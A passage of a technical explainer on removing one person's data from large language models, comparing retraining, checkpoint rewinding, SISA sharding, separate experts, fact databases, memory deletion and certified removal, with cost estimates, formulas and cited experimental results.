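The longest wait is a full interval plus a run, because a request that arrives just after one run starts must wait for the next run to start and finish. Monthly runs would cost $600 million a year and would still leave some people waiting about three months, the most that the GDPR allows for a reply. The runs would also overlap, so the developer would need more than one cluster. The cost of honouring one person's objection also depends on how many other people object, so a developer with only 1,000 requests a year would pay ten times as much per request for the same waiting times.

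Shrishak describes a way to make the wait for retraining more acceptable. The developer trains the model with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can change the result. When someone asks for their data to be removed, the developer deletes the stored copy immediately but keeps using the model until enough requests have accumulated, then retires it and trains a new one. Shrishak gives no number for "enough", and it is hard to see how a developer would choose one.

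A developer that plans to train a successor anyway could leave out the 10,000 people's documents at almost no extra cost. At 150,000 tokens per person, the documents make up 0.01% of the corpus. Removing them could still make the model noticeably worse in places, for example in a small language whose speakers made many of the requests. Shrishak recommends checking accuracy for subgroups after unlearning, since some groups make more requests than others. Handling the requests together should also make it harder for someone comparing the old and new models to work out whose data was deleted. But an objection takes full effect only when the old model goes out of service, and the developer may keep it running after releasing the successor.

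### Going back to a checkpoint

During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which they can resume. NVIDIA saved one every 25 billion tokens. When training became unstable at around 8 trillion tokens, and again at around 16 trillion, its engineers resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

A developer could respond to an objection in the same way, by going back to the last checkpoint before the model was first trained on any of the person's documents and repeating the rest of the run without them. The result would still be exact, because those documents had not yet affected the weights at that checkpoint.

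How much rewinding saves depends on when the person's first document appeared in training. If the developer shuffled the corpus, a single document is equally likely to fall anywhere, so rewinding saves half of the $50 million run on average, or $25 million. If there are 300 documents, they divide the run into 301 stretches of equal average length, and only the stretch before the first document can be kept. On average that stretch is about 50 billion tokens, which saves about $166,000.

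Pooling people's objections removes even this saving. If 10,000 people have 300 documents each, the first of their 3 million documents appears on average after about 5 million tokens, long before the first checkpoint.

However, training data are not always in random order. NVIDIA first used 15 trillion tokens of varied text and then 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, and a category of legal texts appears only in the second phase. If someone's data appeared only in that phase, perhaps in a court judgment, repeating the last quarter of the run without it would be enough. Late texts were also the easiest to extract in the Hubble experiments, so removal may matter most for the documents that require the least retraining.

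Rewinding works only if the developer has kept its checkpoints. At NVIDIA's interval, the model in the example would have 600 checkpoints, which would take up 480 terabytes at two bytes per weight, plus some further data for each to allow training to resume. Storing all this would cost little compared with retraining. However, every checkpoint saved after the first document is also influenced by that document, so the developer would have to delete those too.

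### What a retrained model can still know

A model retrained without the 300 documents may still know a good deal about the person. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the standard removes only the additional knowledge that the model had because of the forget set. The paper proposes calling this "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. In the example, the person's employer may also appear on a colleague's website or in a news article that the developer keeps on freedom-of-expression grounds. The new model can learn the employer from these sources, so the chatbot might still give the same answer even if the retraining is exact.

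Copies that the developer misses have the same effect, and they can be hard to find in current training data. About a third of the data mixture in the first phase of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training was synthetic web text. NVIDIA's model card lists large datasets that other language models produced from web pages, including rephrased text and 390 billion tokens of translations. Someone's forum post could survive in such a dataset as a paraphrase without the username, or in another language. A search for the original wording would miss it, but a model can still memorise personal details from paraphrases.

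Synthetic text can also carry over what the model that wrote it had learned, so if the developer used the old model to write training material for the new one, the 300 documents can still influence the new model after they are removed. NVIDIA also used several models from other developers to write its synthetic text, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and it cannot retrain those on their original data. For most people the risk is probably small where the synthetic text consists of maths problems or code, but it is larger where a model has rewritten web pages about people.

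Retraining one model does not change other models that learned from it. In distillation, developers train a model to imitate another's outputs. DeepSeek trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. To remove a document's influence from a group of models linked this way, the developer would have to retrain them in order, starting with the earliest one that used the document, and pay for each retraining.

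A developer cannot change or delete copies of a model that other people have downloaded. NVIDIA released training data as well as the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, so people may have copies of both the documents and the model. Xu and colleagues point out that even if these people confirm they have deleted everything, this does not verify the deletion. Most people who have downloaded a model could not retrain it. In Islam and Zaman's audit, none of the 27 releases with open weights but limited access to other materials provided the training code or met the requirements for replicating the data, while all 14 open-source releases did both.

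### Keeping everyone's data in order to remove one person's

Retraining also requires the developer to still have the dataset. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* names the need to store all of it as the method's main drawback. The developer must keep millions of people's documents so that it can later train without one person's. This is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, under which a controller should not keep personal data for longer than necessary.

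A developer that has deleted the corpus can scrape the web again and leave out the person's documents. Many pages will have changed or disappeared, so the new model will differ from the one the old corpus would have produced without the 300 documents, and this is not exact unlearning in the technical sense. That hardly matters to the person who objects, because training on a completely different corpus without their documents would honour the objection just as well. Keeping everything else in the model the same mainly benefits the developer.

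## Can a model be built so that one person's data comes out cheaply?

Retraining is expensive because any document can affect every weight. A developer can avoid this by dividing the data into parts before training and letting each part affect only some of the weights. If a person later objects, the developer has to retrain only the weights that their documents could have affected.

### Splitting the data before training

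The best-known method of this kind is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed it with laws such as the GDPR in mind. It has five steps:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into separate parts, called shards, and divides each shard into slices. Every document is in exactly one shard.
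2. The developer trains one sub-model on each shard. The sub-models exchange nothing during training.
3. Each sub-model trains on one slice, then on two, then on three, until it has used the whole shard. The developer saves its weights before adding each new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, every sub-model receives the input, and the system takes a majority vote or averages the predictions.
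5. When someone asks for a document's removal, the developer deletes it, loads the weights saved before its slice and repeats that sub-model's training from there. The other sub-models stay as they are.

The result is exact unlearning, because the document never affected the other sub-models or the saved weights. But according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee assumes that people's requests do not depend on the published model, which is false when someone objects because a chatbot repeated their address. The random split then partly determines which documents people ask to have removed, so what remains is no longer like a fresh random split of the remaining documents. The paper obtains a guarantee for such requests too, by drawing the shards independently of one another.

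With 20 shards, removing one document from the model in the running example costs a twentieth of a full run, or $2.5 million instead of $50 million. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that slicing reduces the expected work for one request by a third at most. The saving is limited because each step repeats all the earlier slices, so most of the work falls in the last steps, which the developer must redo for nearly every request. A language model that goes through its corpus only once doesn't repeat earlier slices, so the saved weights work like ordinary checkpoints and halve the cost on average, to $1.25 million.

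The original experiments used classifiers that are tiny by current standards, with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Dataset | Contents | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 250,000 shopping records, 2 classes | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 605,000 images of digits, 10 classes | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| Mini-ImageNet | 129,000 photos, 100 classes | 4 | 8.01 times | 16.7 points |
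| ImageNet | 1.28 million photos, 1,000 classes | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The drop on ImageNet is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Sharding reduced accuracy most where there were many classes, because each sub-model was trained on few examples of each. Averaging the sub-models' predictions instead of counting votes recovered about four percentage points on ImageNet.

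### How many shards do 300 documents touch?

Suppose the developer places *m* documents at random in *S* shards. One document misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^m. The chance that at least one lands there is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/S)^m. Adding this up over all the shards gives:

expected number of shards touched = S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^m)

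With 20 shards, ten documents would be spread across about 8 of them, and 60 documents across about 19. The person's 300 documents would almost certainly be spread across all 20, since the expected number of shards without any is about four in a million. The developer would have to retrain every sub-model, at the full cost of $50 million. Checkpoints would save only about 7% of that, because each shard contains about 15 of the documents and the first usually comes early.

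The formula also accounts for much of the variation in the table above. Four requests touch fewer than 4 of 20 shards, but 39 requests touch about 17. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard, when 95% of the shards would be touched according to the formula.

More shards would make removal cheaper, but each sub-model would have less to learn from. Without checkpoints, the figures for the running example are:

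| Shards | Tokens per shard | Removing one document | Shards touched by 300 documents | Removing 300 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 750 billion | $2.5 million | 20 | $50 million |
| 100 | 150 billion | $500,000 | 95 | $48 million |
| 1,000 | 15 billion | $50,000 | 259 | $13 million |
| 10,000 | 1.5 billion | $5,000 | 296 | $1.5 million |

The 1.5 billion tokens in the last row are far too few to train a useful chatbot, though the row looks affordable. Even on their easier datasets, Bourtoule and colleagues lost more than five points of accuracy when they used more than 20 shards.

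### Keeping one person's documents together

If all 300 documents were in the same shard, removing them would again cost $2.5 million. A developer that trains on its users' chats can arrange this by assigning each account to one shard.

With web text, the developer would first have to work out whom each document is about. Many documents concern several people. If a news item names one person and a colleague, both people's documents have to go in the same shard. The colleague appears in articles with others, whose documents must then go there too. A large part of the population would probably end up in one shard.

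Copies of a person's data on other sites cause a further problem. Other users can quote their forum post, dozens of newspapers can print the same agency report about them, and another site can mirror their staff page. If the developer fails to recognise a copy and puts it in another shard, retraining the shard that held the original doesn't remove the copy's influence.

A developer can instead group documents by how likely someone is to request their removal. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company operating in three countries, where people in one country asked for deletion up to ten times as often as people in the others. Sorting the data by this likelihood reduced retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. Shrishak also suggests putting the data most likely to attract requests in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could be unfair. People who already get bad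 results from models may ask for deletion more often, and grouping their data could make predictions about them worse.

Even perfect grouping stops helping once enough people object. If 10,000 requests arrive each year, one day's requests come from about 27 people, whose documents would be spread across about 15 of the 20 shards.

### Why developers do not shard whole language models

Each of the 20 sub-models would learn from 750 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion. If a fact appears in 40 documents, each shard would contain only about two of them. The sub-models would have the most trouble with rare facts, since even ordinary models have difficulty learning them, as *Co-LMLM* (2026), a paper on language models with an external memory, notes. Averaging the outputs cannot restore a fact that none of the sub-models learned.

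Every answer would also cost more. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, point out that splitting the data into *n* shards multiplies the cost of running the system by *n*. They propose counting how many queries a system can answer per deletion request before the extra running cost uses up the saving. Applied to the example, the calculation goes like this:

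- Removing one document from a 20-shard model, instead of retraining an ordinary model, saves 95% of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵.
- Each token then needs 19 additional passes through a model with 400 billion weights. At two operations per weight, that is about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations.
- The saving is gone after about 2.25 trillion tokens.

For a chatbot that processes a trillion tokens a day, the extra cost of running the sub-models would cancel out the saving on retraining in just over two days. Sharding would therefore save money only for a developer that otherwise retrained the whole model every couple of days, which nobody does. Twenty sub-models with 20 billion weights each would cost no more to run than the original, but each would be much less capable.

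*SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, describes a basic dilemma in which more shards mean more models to train and maintain, while fewer shards mean more retraining per deletion. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights.

Tavory (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, avoids most retraining by making part of the model a set of sums. The developer can remove one example's contribution exactly by subtracting it from the sums, which is not possible with ordinary weights. Tavory, who works at Meta, tested this on 15 classification datasets, assuming that one deletion in 200 would still require a full rebuild. Accuracy was within two points of SISA on 11 of them, and on tasks with few classes deletion was 4 to 483 times faster. However, this version removes only an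 example's label and keeps the input. Removing both requires building the fixed part of the model without any deletable data, which lowers accuracy further. The method also seems a poor fit for chatbots, because each token a language model produces is one of tens of thousands of possibilities.

### A separate part of the model for each data source

A less drastic design trains a common base model on data that nobody is likely to withdraw, and trains separate parts on the remaining data. These parts can be adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights no longer change. If a developer uses customers' chats only to train adapters, it can honour a customer's objection by retraining one adapter. Bourtoule and colleagues tried a similar approach with images, starting from a model already trained on ImageNet and sharding only its further training on another dataset.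 With ten shards, accuracy fell by about four points, and top-5 accuracy by less than one.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models on a larger scale. The model, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token. The team first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of general web text. Each data owner then copies the public model's expert blocks and trains the copy on its own data, keeping everything else frozen. Because every new expert is trained to work alongside the same frozen public expert, the owners can later combine their experts without sharing data. To withdraw a dataset, the operator deletes its expert and the matching row of the router.

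The final model has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 points on 31 tasks, against 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller test with four experts, Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with models trained on all the data without restrictions. FlexOlmo scored 47.8, which was better than the unrestricted model with the same amount of computing (46.3) but worse than the one with the same amount of data (51.5). When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks.

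The FlexOlmo researchers also tested how much training text an attacker could recover. They took 10,000 documents from the maths data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and sampled ten continuations. An ordinary stand-alone model trained on the maths data reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost word for word. FlexOlmo with its maths expert reproduced 0.7%, and a public model that had never seen the maths data reproduced 0.1%. Deleting an expert therefore removes a small source of leaks.

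The guarantee is strongest for the plain version of FlexOlmo. The best-scoring version adds an optional last step, in which the team adjusts the whole router on public text with all the experts in place. After that step, the router rows for the other experts also depend on the expert that someone may later delete. Removing that expert's block and router row is then not quite the same as never having used the data, unless the operator repeats the adjustment. Skipping the step lowers the score by about one point.

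The main difficulty for one person is that data is removed a whole dataset at a time. The person's news items would be in the news expert, the forum posts perhaps in the Reddit expert and the staff page in the public model. A developer would not delete all news to honour one objection, but could retrain the news expert without the person's articles. At this scale, that would cost a few thousand dollars at the example's rates, because each expert trains on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model used in three days on 512 chips. The staff page is much harder to remove, because all the other experts started from the public model and would need retraining too.

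Giving every source its own expert would not solve this. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the number of weights would grow with the number of sources, which can run into the millions, and that the model could not learn anything general in weights that sources do not share. Sorting documents into fixed subjects is also difficult because, as *EMO* (2026) notes, someone has to label the whole corpus. In *EMO*'s design, the router picks a small group of experts for each document, and the experts come to specialise without labels. That makes it easier to run only part of a model, but many people's documents would still pass through the same experts.

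### Examples in the prompt

Developers can also adapt a finished model without changing any weights by putting worked examples in the prompt. A company might include three old customer emails with good replies so that the model answers new emails the same way. If one of those customers objects, the company takes their email out of the prompt.

For exact unlearning, the company must also choose the remaining examples as if the deleted email had never been available. This can take a lot of computation if the selection uses the whole dataset. Muresanu and colleagues group similar examples, take the one nearest the centre of each group and round the centres to a coarse grid. Removing one example then rarely moves a centre, so there is usually nothing to recompute. In tests with the language model LLaMA on 15 tasks, the method was about as accurate as SISA on several but clearly not on all.

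Deletion takes almost no computation, but longer prompts increase the computation needed for each answer. On a test about sports, using two examples in the prompt took less computation than ordinary fine-tuning with retraining, as long as the system handled fewer than about 5,200 queries per deletion request. The limit was about 2,700 queries for four-shard SISA and about 2,600 for four examples in the prompt. A busy service would quickly exceed all three limits.

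### Facts in a database instead of the weights

If the main worry is that a model will reveal facts about someone, the developer can try to keep those facts out of the weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), a smaller language model first marks facts in the training text as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, born in, Ajaccio". These facts go into a database. In the new model's training text, "Ajaccio" appears as the result of a database lookup. The error calculation skips that word, so the model learns to look up the fact instead of predicting it. The operator can make the model forget a fact by deleting its database entry.

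Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 382 million weights on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, which yielded 54.6 million facts. When the largest model wrote biographies, 31.9% of its statements were correct, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size. They tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, using a model with about a billion weights. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never trained on that 5%.

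Deleting an entry does less than removing a document, because the weights were still trained on the rest of the document and on any fact that the marking software missed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights. With the database switched off, their largest model could still complete 38.5% of the statements in a test of factual knowledge, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model, although some of the answers may have been easy to guess. The design also covers only short facts about named entities. Its successor, *Co-LMLM*, drops the fixed format and stores passages of factual text in a searchable index.

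In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) checked where deleted facts survive. They asked the 382-million-weight model the same questions in three conditions: with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups disabled. A correct answer in the last condition must come from the weights, while one that appears after deletion only when lookups work must come from other entries in the database. The audit covered 12,228 deletions, using six ways of asking and 13 databases. One was the original database, and the other 12 were small databases that the researchers built, most of them to make deletion difficult.

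With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases. With lookups enabled, it still gave the answer in 0.7% of cases for the original database and in 13.6% for the most difficult kind. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model found another entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the country's government. In the most difficult case, the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly even with the full database, so the 13.6% means that about two-fifths of its correct answers survived deletion.

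The 0.11% figure also needs caution. The audit's settings push the model to attempt a lookup, and with lookups disabled it receives "unknown" in reply. What it writes next may be a poor guide to what someone with access to the weights could extract, and the 38.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured in a different test suggests that the weights do hold some information. The audit is more informative about the database. If the operator deletes the entry for a person's employer but keeps the employer's staff list, the chatbot can still find out where the person works.

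### Deleting something from an assistant's memory

AI assistants remember earlier conversations, and a user may want an assistant to forget a single exchange. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tested this with Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. As the model reads a conversation, it computes and stores rows of numbers that it uses to produce later replies. Ramesh added software that records which rows belong to which exchange. Deleting an exchange blocks its rows and recalculates how much the remaining older rows count, without changing the model's weights.

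Ramesh compared the edited memory with one rebuilt by having the model reread the conversation without the deleted exchange. In 96 test conversations, the assistant disclosed the deleted answer 15 times after the edit and 13 times after a rebuild. When Ramesh left the exchange in memory and only told the assistant to forget it, the assistant disclosed the answer 54 times. Some disclosures remained after a rebuild, possibly because the assistant could guess the answer or infer it from the rest of the conversation.

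Still, the edited memory differed from one that had never held the exchange. The model had already read the exchange when it stored later rows, so those rows may carry its influence. Ramesh ran a membership inference test on 16 records, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores for individual records ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. Pooling all the records gave 0.517, which would have hidden most of the signal.

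The edit was also slow, taking about 25 seconds in a separate timing test. Rebuilding the memory took as long with the added software, but only 0.7 seconds with the unmodified model. An optimised version might be faster, but for conversations of this length, rebuilding with the unmodified model is quicker and more thorough. Neither method removes a detail repeated in a later message unless the user asks for that message to be deleted too.

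### Too late for a finished model

Developers have to choose sharding, separate experts or a fact database before they train a model. They can add prompt examples and an editable memory to a finished model, but these only make it easier to remove data that arrives afterwards. In the example, the 300 documents are already in the model's weights. To switch to one of the first three designs, the developer would have to train the model again from the beginning, and could then leave the documents out anyway.

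## What does certified removal prove, and for which models?

Certified removal starts from the existing model. The developer shifts its weights by a calculated amount and adds random noise to cover the remaining error. The developer can then prove a limit on how well anyone could tell the result apart from a model trained without the forget set. This works well for simple models. Researchers have also tested it on neural networks, but only ones tens of thousands of times smaller than the model in the running example.

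### How close is close enough?

The usual definition goes back to work by Guo and colleagues in 2020, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, extend to neural networks. Choose any property that a finished model either has or lacks, such as naming the person's real employer when asked. Training and removal both involve chance, so each has some probability of producing a model with that property. A removal procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if two inequalities hold for every such property:

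P(property after removal) ≤ e^ε × P(property after training without the data) + δ

P(property after training without the data) ≤ e^ε × P(property after removal) + δ

ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare exceptions. If both are zero, the result is exact unlearning. With ε = 1, the ratio can be at most e, about 2.7. If 1% of models trained without the person's documents output the person's correct employer, at most about 2.7% plus δ can do so after removal.

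ε also limits how sure an observer can become, from studying a model's weights, about whether it came from removal or from clean training. Leaving δ aside, an observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can become at most 73% sure when ε is 1, 88% sure when ε is 2, and 99.995% sure when ε is 10. A certificate with a large ε therefore guarantees very little.

The guarantee covers every possible test of the new model, including tests with full access to its weights, but not tests that also use the old model. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) trained an image classifier on photos of 100 celebrities and then removed some of them. A membership inference test that compared the old and new models scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, even when the new model came from full retraining. If people have already downloaded the old weights, a certificate for the new ones cannot prevent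 this comparison.

A certificate does not show that the model performs well. Mu and Klabjan point out that a developer could satisfy the definition by drawing the weights at random both after removal and after retraining. Many papers also compare the result with a model retrained through the same noisy procedure, rather than with an ordinary retrained model. This makes little difference to the person who objected, since neither retrained model used their data, but it means the developer has to measure the loss of quality separately.

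### One corrected step in a linear model

The original method applies to linear models, such as a logistic regression that sorts emails into spam and other mail. Each feature of an email has one weight, and the model adds up the weighted features. Training looks for the weights *w* that minimise this loss over *n* records:

loss(w) = sum of the errors on all records + (λn/2) × ‖w‖² + b·w

The middle term is regularisation, which penalises large weights, and λ (lambda) sets its strength. The last term adds noise through a random vector *b*, which the developer draws before training and keeps secret. The entries of *b* have standard deviation σ (sigma). Without this term, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The noise tilts the bowl slightly in a random direction.

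At the lowest point, the gradient is zero. When someone asks for a record's removal, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates Δ, the part of the gradient that came from that record, including its share of the regularisation.
2. It calculates the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining records. This describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.
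3. It moves the weights from *w* to w + H⁻¹Δ. This is called a Newton step.

If the bowl were exactly quadratic, the step would end at the lowest point for the remaining records. The real bowl is only approximately quadratic, so a small gradient remains. Suppose that each record's features have a total length of at most 1, that no record contributes a gradient longer than *C*, and that γ (gamma) limits how fast the curvature of the errors can change. Then, with *n* now counting the remaining records:

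length of the step ≤ 2C / (λn)

remaining gradient ≤ γn × (length of the step)² ≤ 4γC² / (λ²n)

The noise hides this remainder. Call the remaining gradient *r*. The new weights are not quite the lowest point of the bowl with tilt *b*, but they are exactly the lowest point of the same bowl with tilt b − r. They are therefore the weights that clean training would have produced if the developer had happened to draw b − r instead. When *r* is small compared with σ, the two draws are almost equally likely, and an observer who doesn't know the tilt cannot tell which case applies. The (ε, δ) guarantee holds as long as:

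remaining gradient ≤ σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

A developer cannot use this version on a model it trained without the noise, because the noise has to be in the loss from the beginning.

### How deletions use up a budget

The right-hand side of the last formula is a limit on the total gradient that deletions may leave. For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4 are safe values. With a million records and λ = 0.01, each deletion then moves the weights by at most 0.0002 and leaves a gradient of at most 0.01. If σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the limit is 2.05.

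The remainders of successive deletions add up, so the developer can remove 204 records. The 205th could exceed the budget, and the developer has to retrain with a newly drawn *b*, after which the full budget is available again. The number of deletions depends heavily on the settings:

| Setting | Remainder per deletion | Budget | Deletions before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.01 | 2.05 | 204 |
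| Stricter guarantee, ε = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.205 | 20 |
| 100,000 records | 0.1 | 2.05 | 20 |
| Weaker regularisation, λ = 0.001 | 1 | 2.05 | 2 |

Someone with 300 records in this dataset would use up one budget and nearly half of the next. The developer should remove the records one at a time, because the bound for a joint step grows with the square of the number of records. Removing all 300 at once would give a bound of 900, compared with a total of 3 for removing them one by one. These are worst-case figures, and a developer can usually make more deletions within the budget by calculating a tighter bound from the actual data each time. Running out of budget does little harm, because retraining a logistic regression takes little compute.

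After each deletion, the guarantee compares the current model with one trained without any of the records deleted so far, and ε stays the same. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes two other certified methods, Descent-to-Delete and Langevin Unlearning, as using the same comparison.

The last row of the table shows that making the regularisation coefficient λ ten times smaller makes each remainder a hundred times larger. But a large λ holds the weights close to zero, so the model fits its data less well. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), the number of passes over the remaining data still depends mainly on the share of data removed and on a regularisation coefficient that must be greater than zero.

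### Why the proof fails for large networks

The proof relies on the loss being convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so retraining without a few documents can end in a different valley from the original model. A step calculated from the slope of the old valley will not lead there. *SoK* calls non-convexity a key barrier to certified unlearning.

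The Newton step also becomes unreliable. It divides the gradient by the curvature, and a network's loss can be nearly flat in some directions and curve downwards in others. Zhang and colleagues note that the inverse of the Hessian can then be arbitrarily large, so the error has no upper limit.

The matrix is also very large, because it has one entry for every pair of weights. For 400 billion weights, that is 1.6 × 10²³ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 320 billion terabytes, while the weights themselves take up 0.8 terabytes. Memory is a problem even for far smaller models. *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians* (2022) puts the memory for the inverse at more than 10 gigabytes for a network with just over 50,000 weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, the computation needed for an exact inversion grows with the cube of the number of weights. In the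 400-billion-weight example, that comes to nearly two billion times the computation of the original training run.

Developers can approximate the Hessian. Keeping only its diagonal takes the least computation, but *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) warns that this discards all information about how weights interact, which matters in deep networks because their parts share so much. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) used another approximation to update a network with 3.3 million weights in under 30 seconds, but with a weaker guarantee. According to Mu and Klabjan's comparison, another method avoids the Hessian by storing as many numbers for each training record as the model has weights. For 30 billion documents of 500 tokens each, that would be 1.2 × 10²² numbers, only 13 times fewer than the Hessian contains.

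Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to networks in two ways. They add regularisation when calculating the Hessian, so that every direction curves upwards, and they keep the weights within a fixed distance *R* of zero during training. They can then limit the distance between their corrected model and the retrained one:

distance ≤ 2R × (MR + λ) / (λ + smallest curvature)

Here *M* limits how fast the Hessian changes. The developer adds noise in proportion to this distance. But in the non-convex case the smallest curvature is negative, which makes the fraction greater than 1 and the bound greater than 2*R*, the farthest apart that two models within distance *R* of zero can be. By this bound, the developer needs at least as much noise after the Newton step as if it had left the weights unchanged. The step may well help in practice, but the certificate does not reflect that.

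Ignoring the assumptions is not safe either. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that a Hessian-based method performed very badly on a network outside the convex case that its proof covers.

### Blurring the old model with noise

More recent methods don't try to calculate the right step. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, start from any finished model and fine-tune it with noise, which makes their method a better match for objections that arrive after training:

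1. If the weights taken together are longer than a set limit, the developer scales them down.
2. It calculates a gradient on the retain set only, caps its length, takes a step and adds random noise to every weight. In one version it also shrinks all the weights slightly each time. It repeats this until the noise is enough for the chosen ε and δ.
3. It trains the model normally on the retain set to repair the damage.

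The guarantee comes from comparing this model with one that never used the forget set but goes through the same steps. The two models start with different weights, but shrinking the weights narrows the gap between them, and the repeated noise masks it. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. The repair in step 3 cannot weaken the guarantee because it does not use the deleted data.

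Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training data with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Their networks had about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. Accuracy fell to almost zero during the noisy phase and then recovered quickly. On CIFAR-10, the best version of their method reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30. The largest savings were therefore at accuracies too low to be useful, since good image classifiers get well over 90% of these photos right.

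Another experiment used ResNet-18, a larger network with about 11 million weights. Nearly all of it was frozen after training on public images, and data was removed only from a small new part at the end. On a harder task with 100 classes, the method reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, against 34 for retraining.

Noise harms larger networks more because it is added to every weight. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the length of the useful gradient has a fixed cap. At the same noise level per weight, the noise in a model with 400 billion weights would be about 4,500 times as long as in one with 20,000. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives an example from a small vision model, ViT-Tiny. Noisy fine-tuning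 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of normal training did not restore it.

They also give a reason to doubt that such guarantees can save much work. The proof covers any starting weights within the limit, including random ones. So if the procedure reliably turns the old model into a good one in a certain number of steps, it must produce a good model from random weights almost as reliably in the same number of steps. Training from random weights on the retain set is retraining, so the procedure cannot guarantee a good model in fewer steps than the fastest possible retraining. If that is right, the seven passes that Koloskova and colleagues saved at 50% accuracy suggest that their retraining was slower than it had to be. The argument applies only where the number of steps does not depend on the starting weights.

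To avoid this, Dolgova and Stich use the distance between the original and the retrained model instead of covering every possible starting point. They also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. When they removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, the procedure took 0.85 minutes and gave a test accuracy of 83.4%, while retraining took 46 minutes and gave 86.1%. Their largest networks were again the size of ResNet-18, about 36,000 times smaller than the model in the example.

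The drawback is that the certificate depends on an estimate of the distance to a retrained model. If the true distance is larger than the estimate, the guarantee is weaker than the certificate states. Nobody knows the true distance without retraining, so Dolgova and Stich estimated it from ten pairs of training runs, which would cost $1 billion in the running example. A developer could reuse the estimate for similar requests, but would need a new one if the kind of deletion changed substantially.

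### Rewinding part of the way

A developer that goes back to a checkpoint from before the person's first document gets exact unlearning, but usually has to repeat almost the whole run. Mu and Klabjan go back less far, repeat the last *K* steps on the retain set and cover the remaining difference with noise. The noise they need is:

σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

Here *m* is the number of deleted records out of *n*, *G* is an upper bound on the size of any record's gradient, and *L* is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient changes. The factor h(K) falls to zero when *K* covers the whole training run, because the method is then ordinary retraining. The formula looks promising for one person, since 300 documents out of 30 billion is only one in 100 million.

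h(K) also contains a factor that is multiplied by 1 + ηL at every repeated step, where η (eta) is the step size. If ηL is 0.01 and the developer repeats half of the 940,000 steps in the example, h(K) has more than 4,000 digits. A much smaller ηL would avoid this, but nobody has shown that large language models satisfy such a condition.

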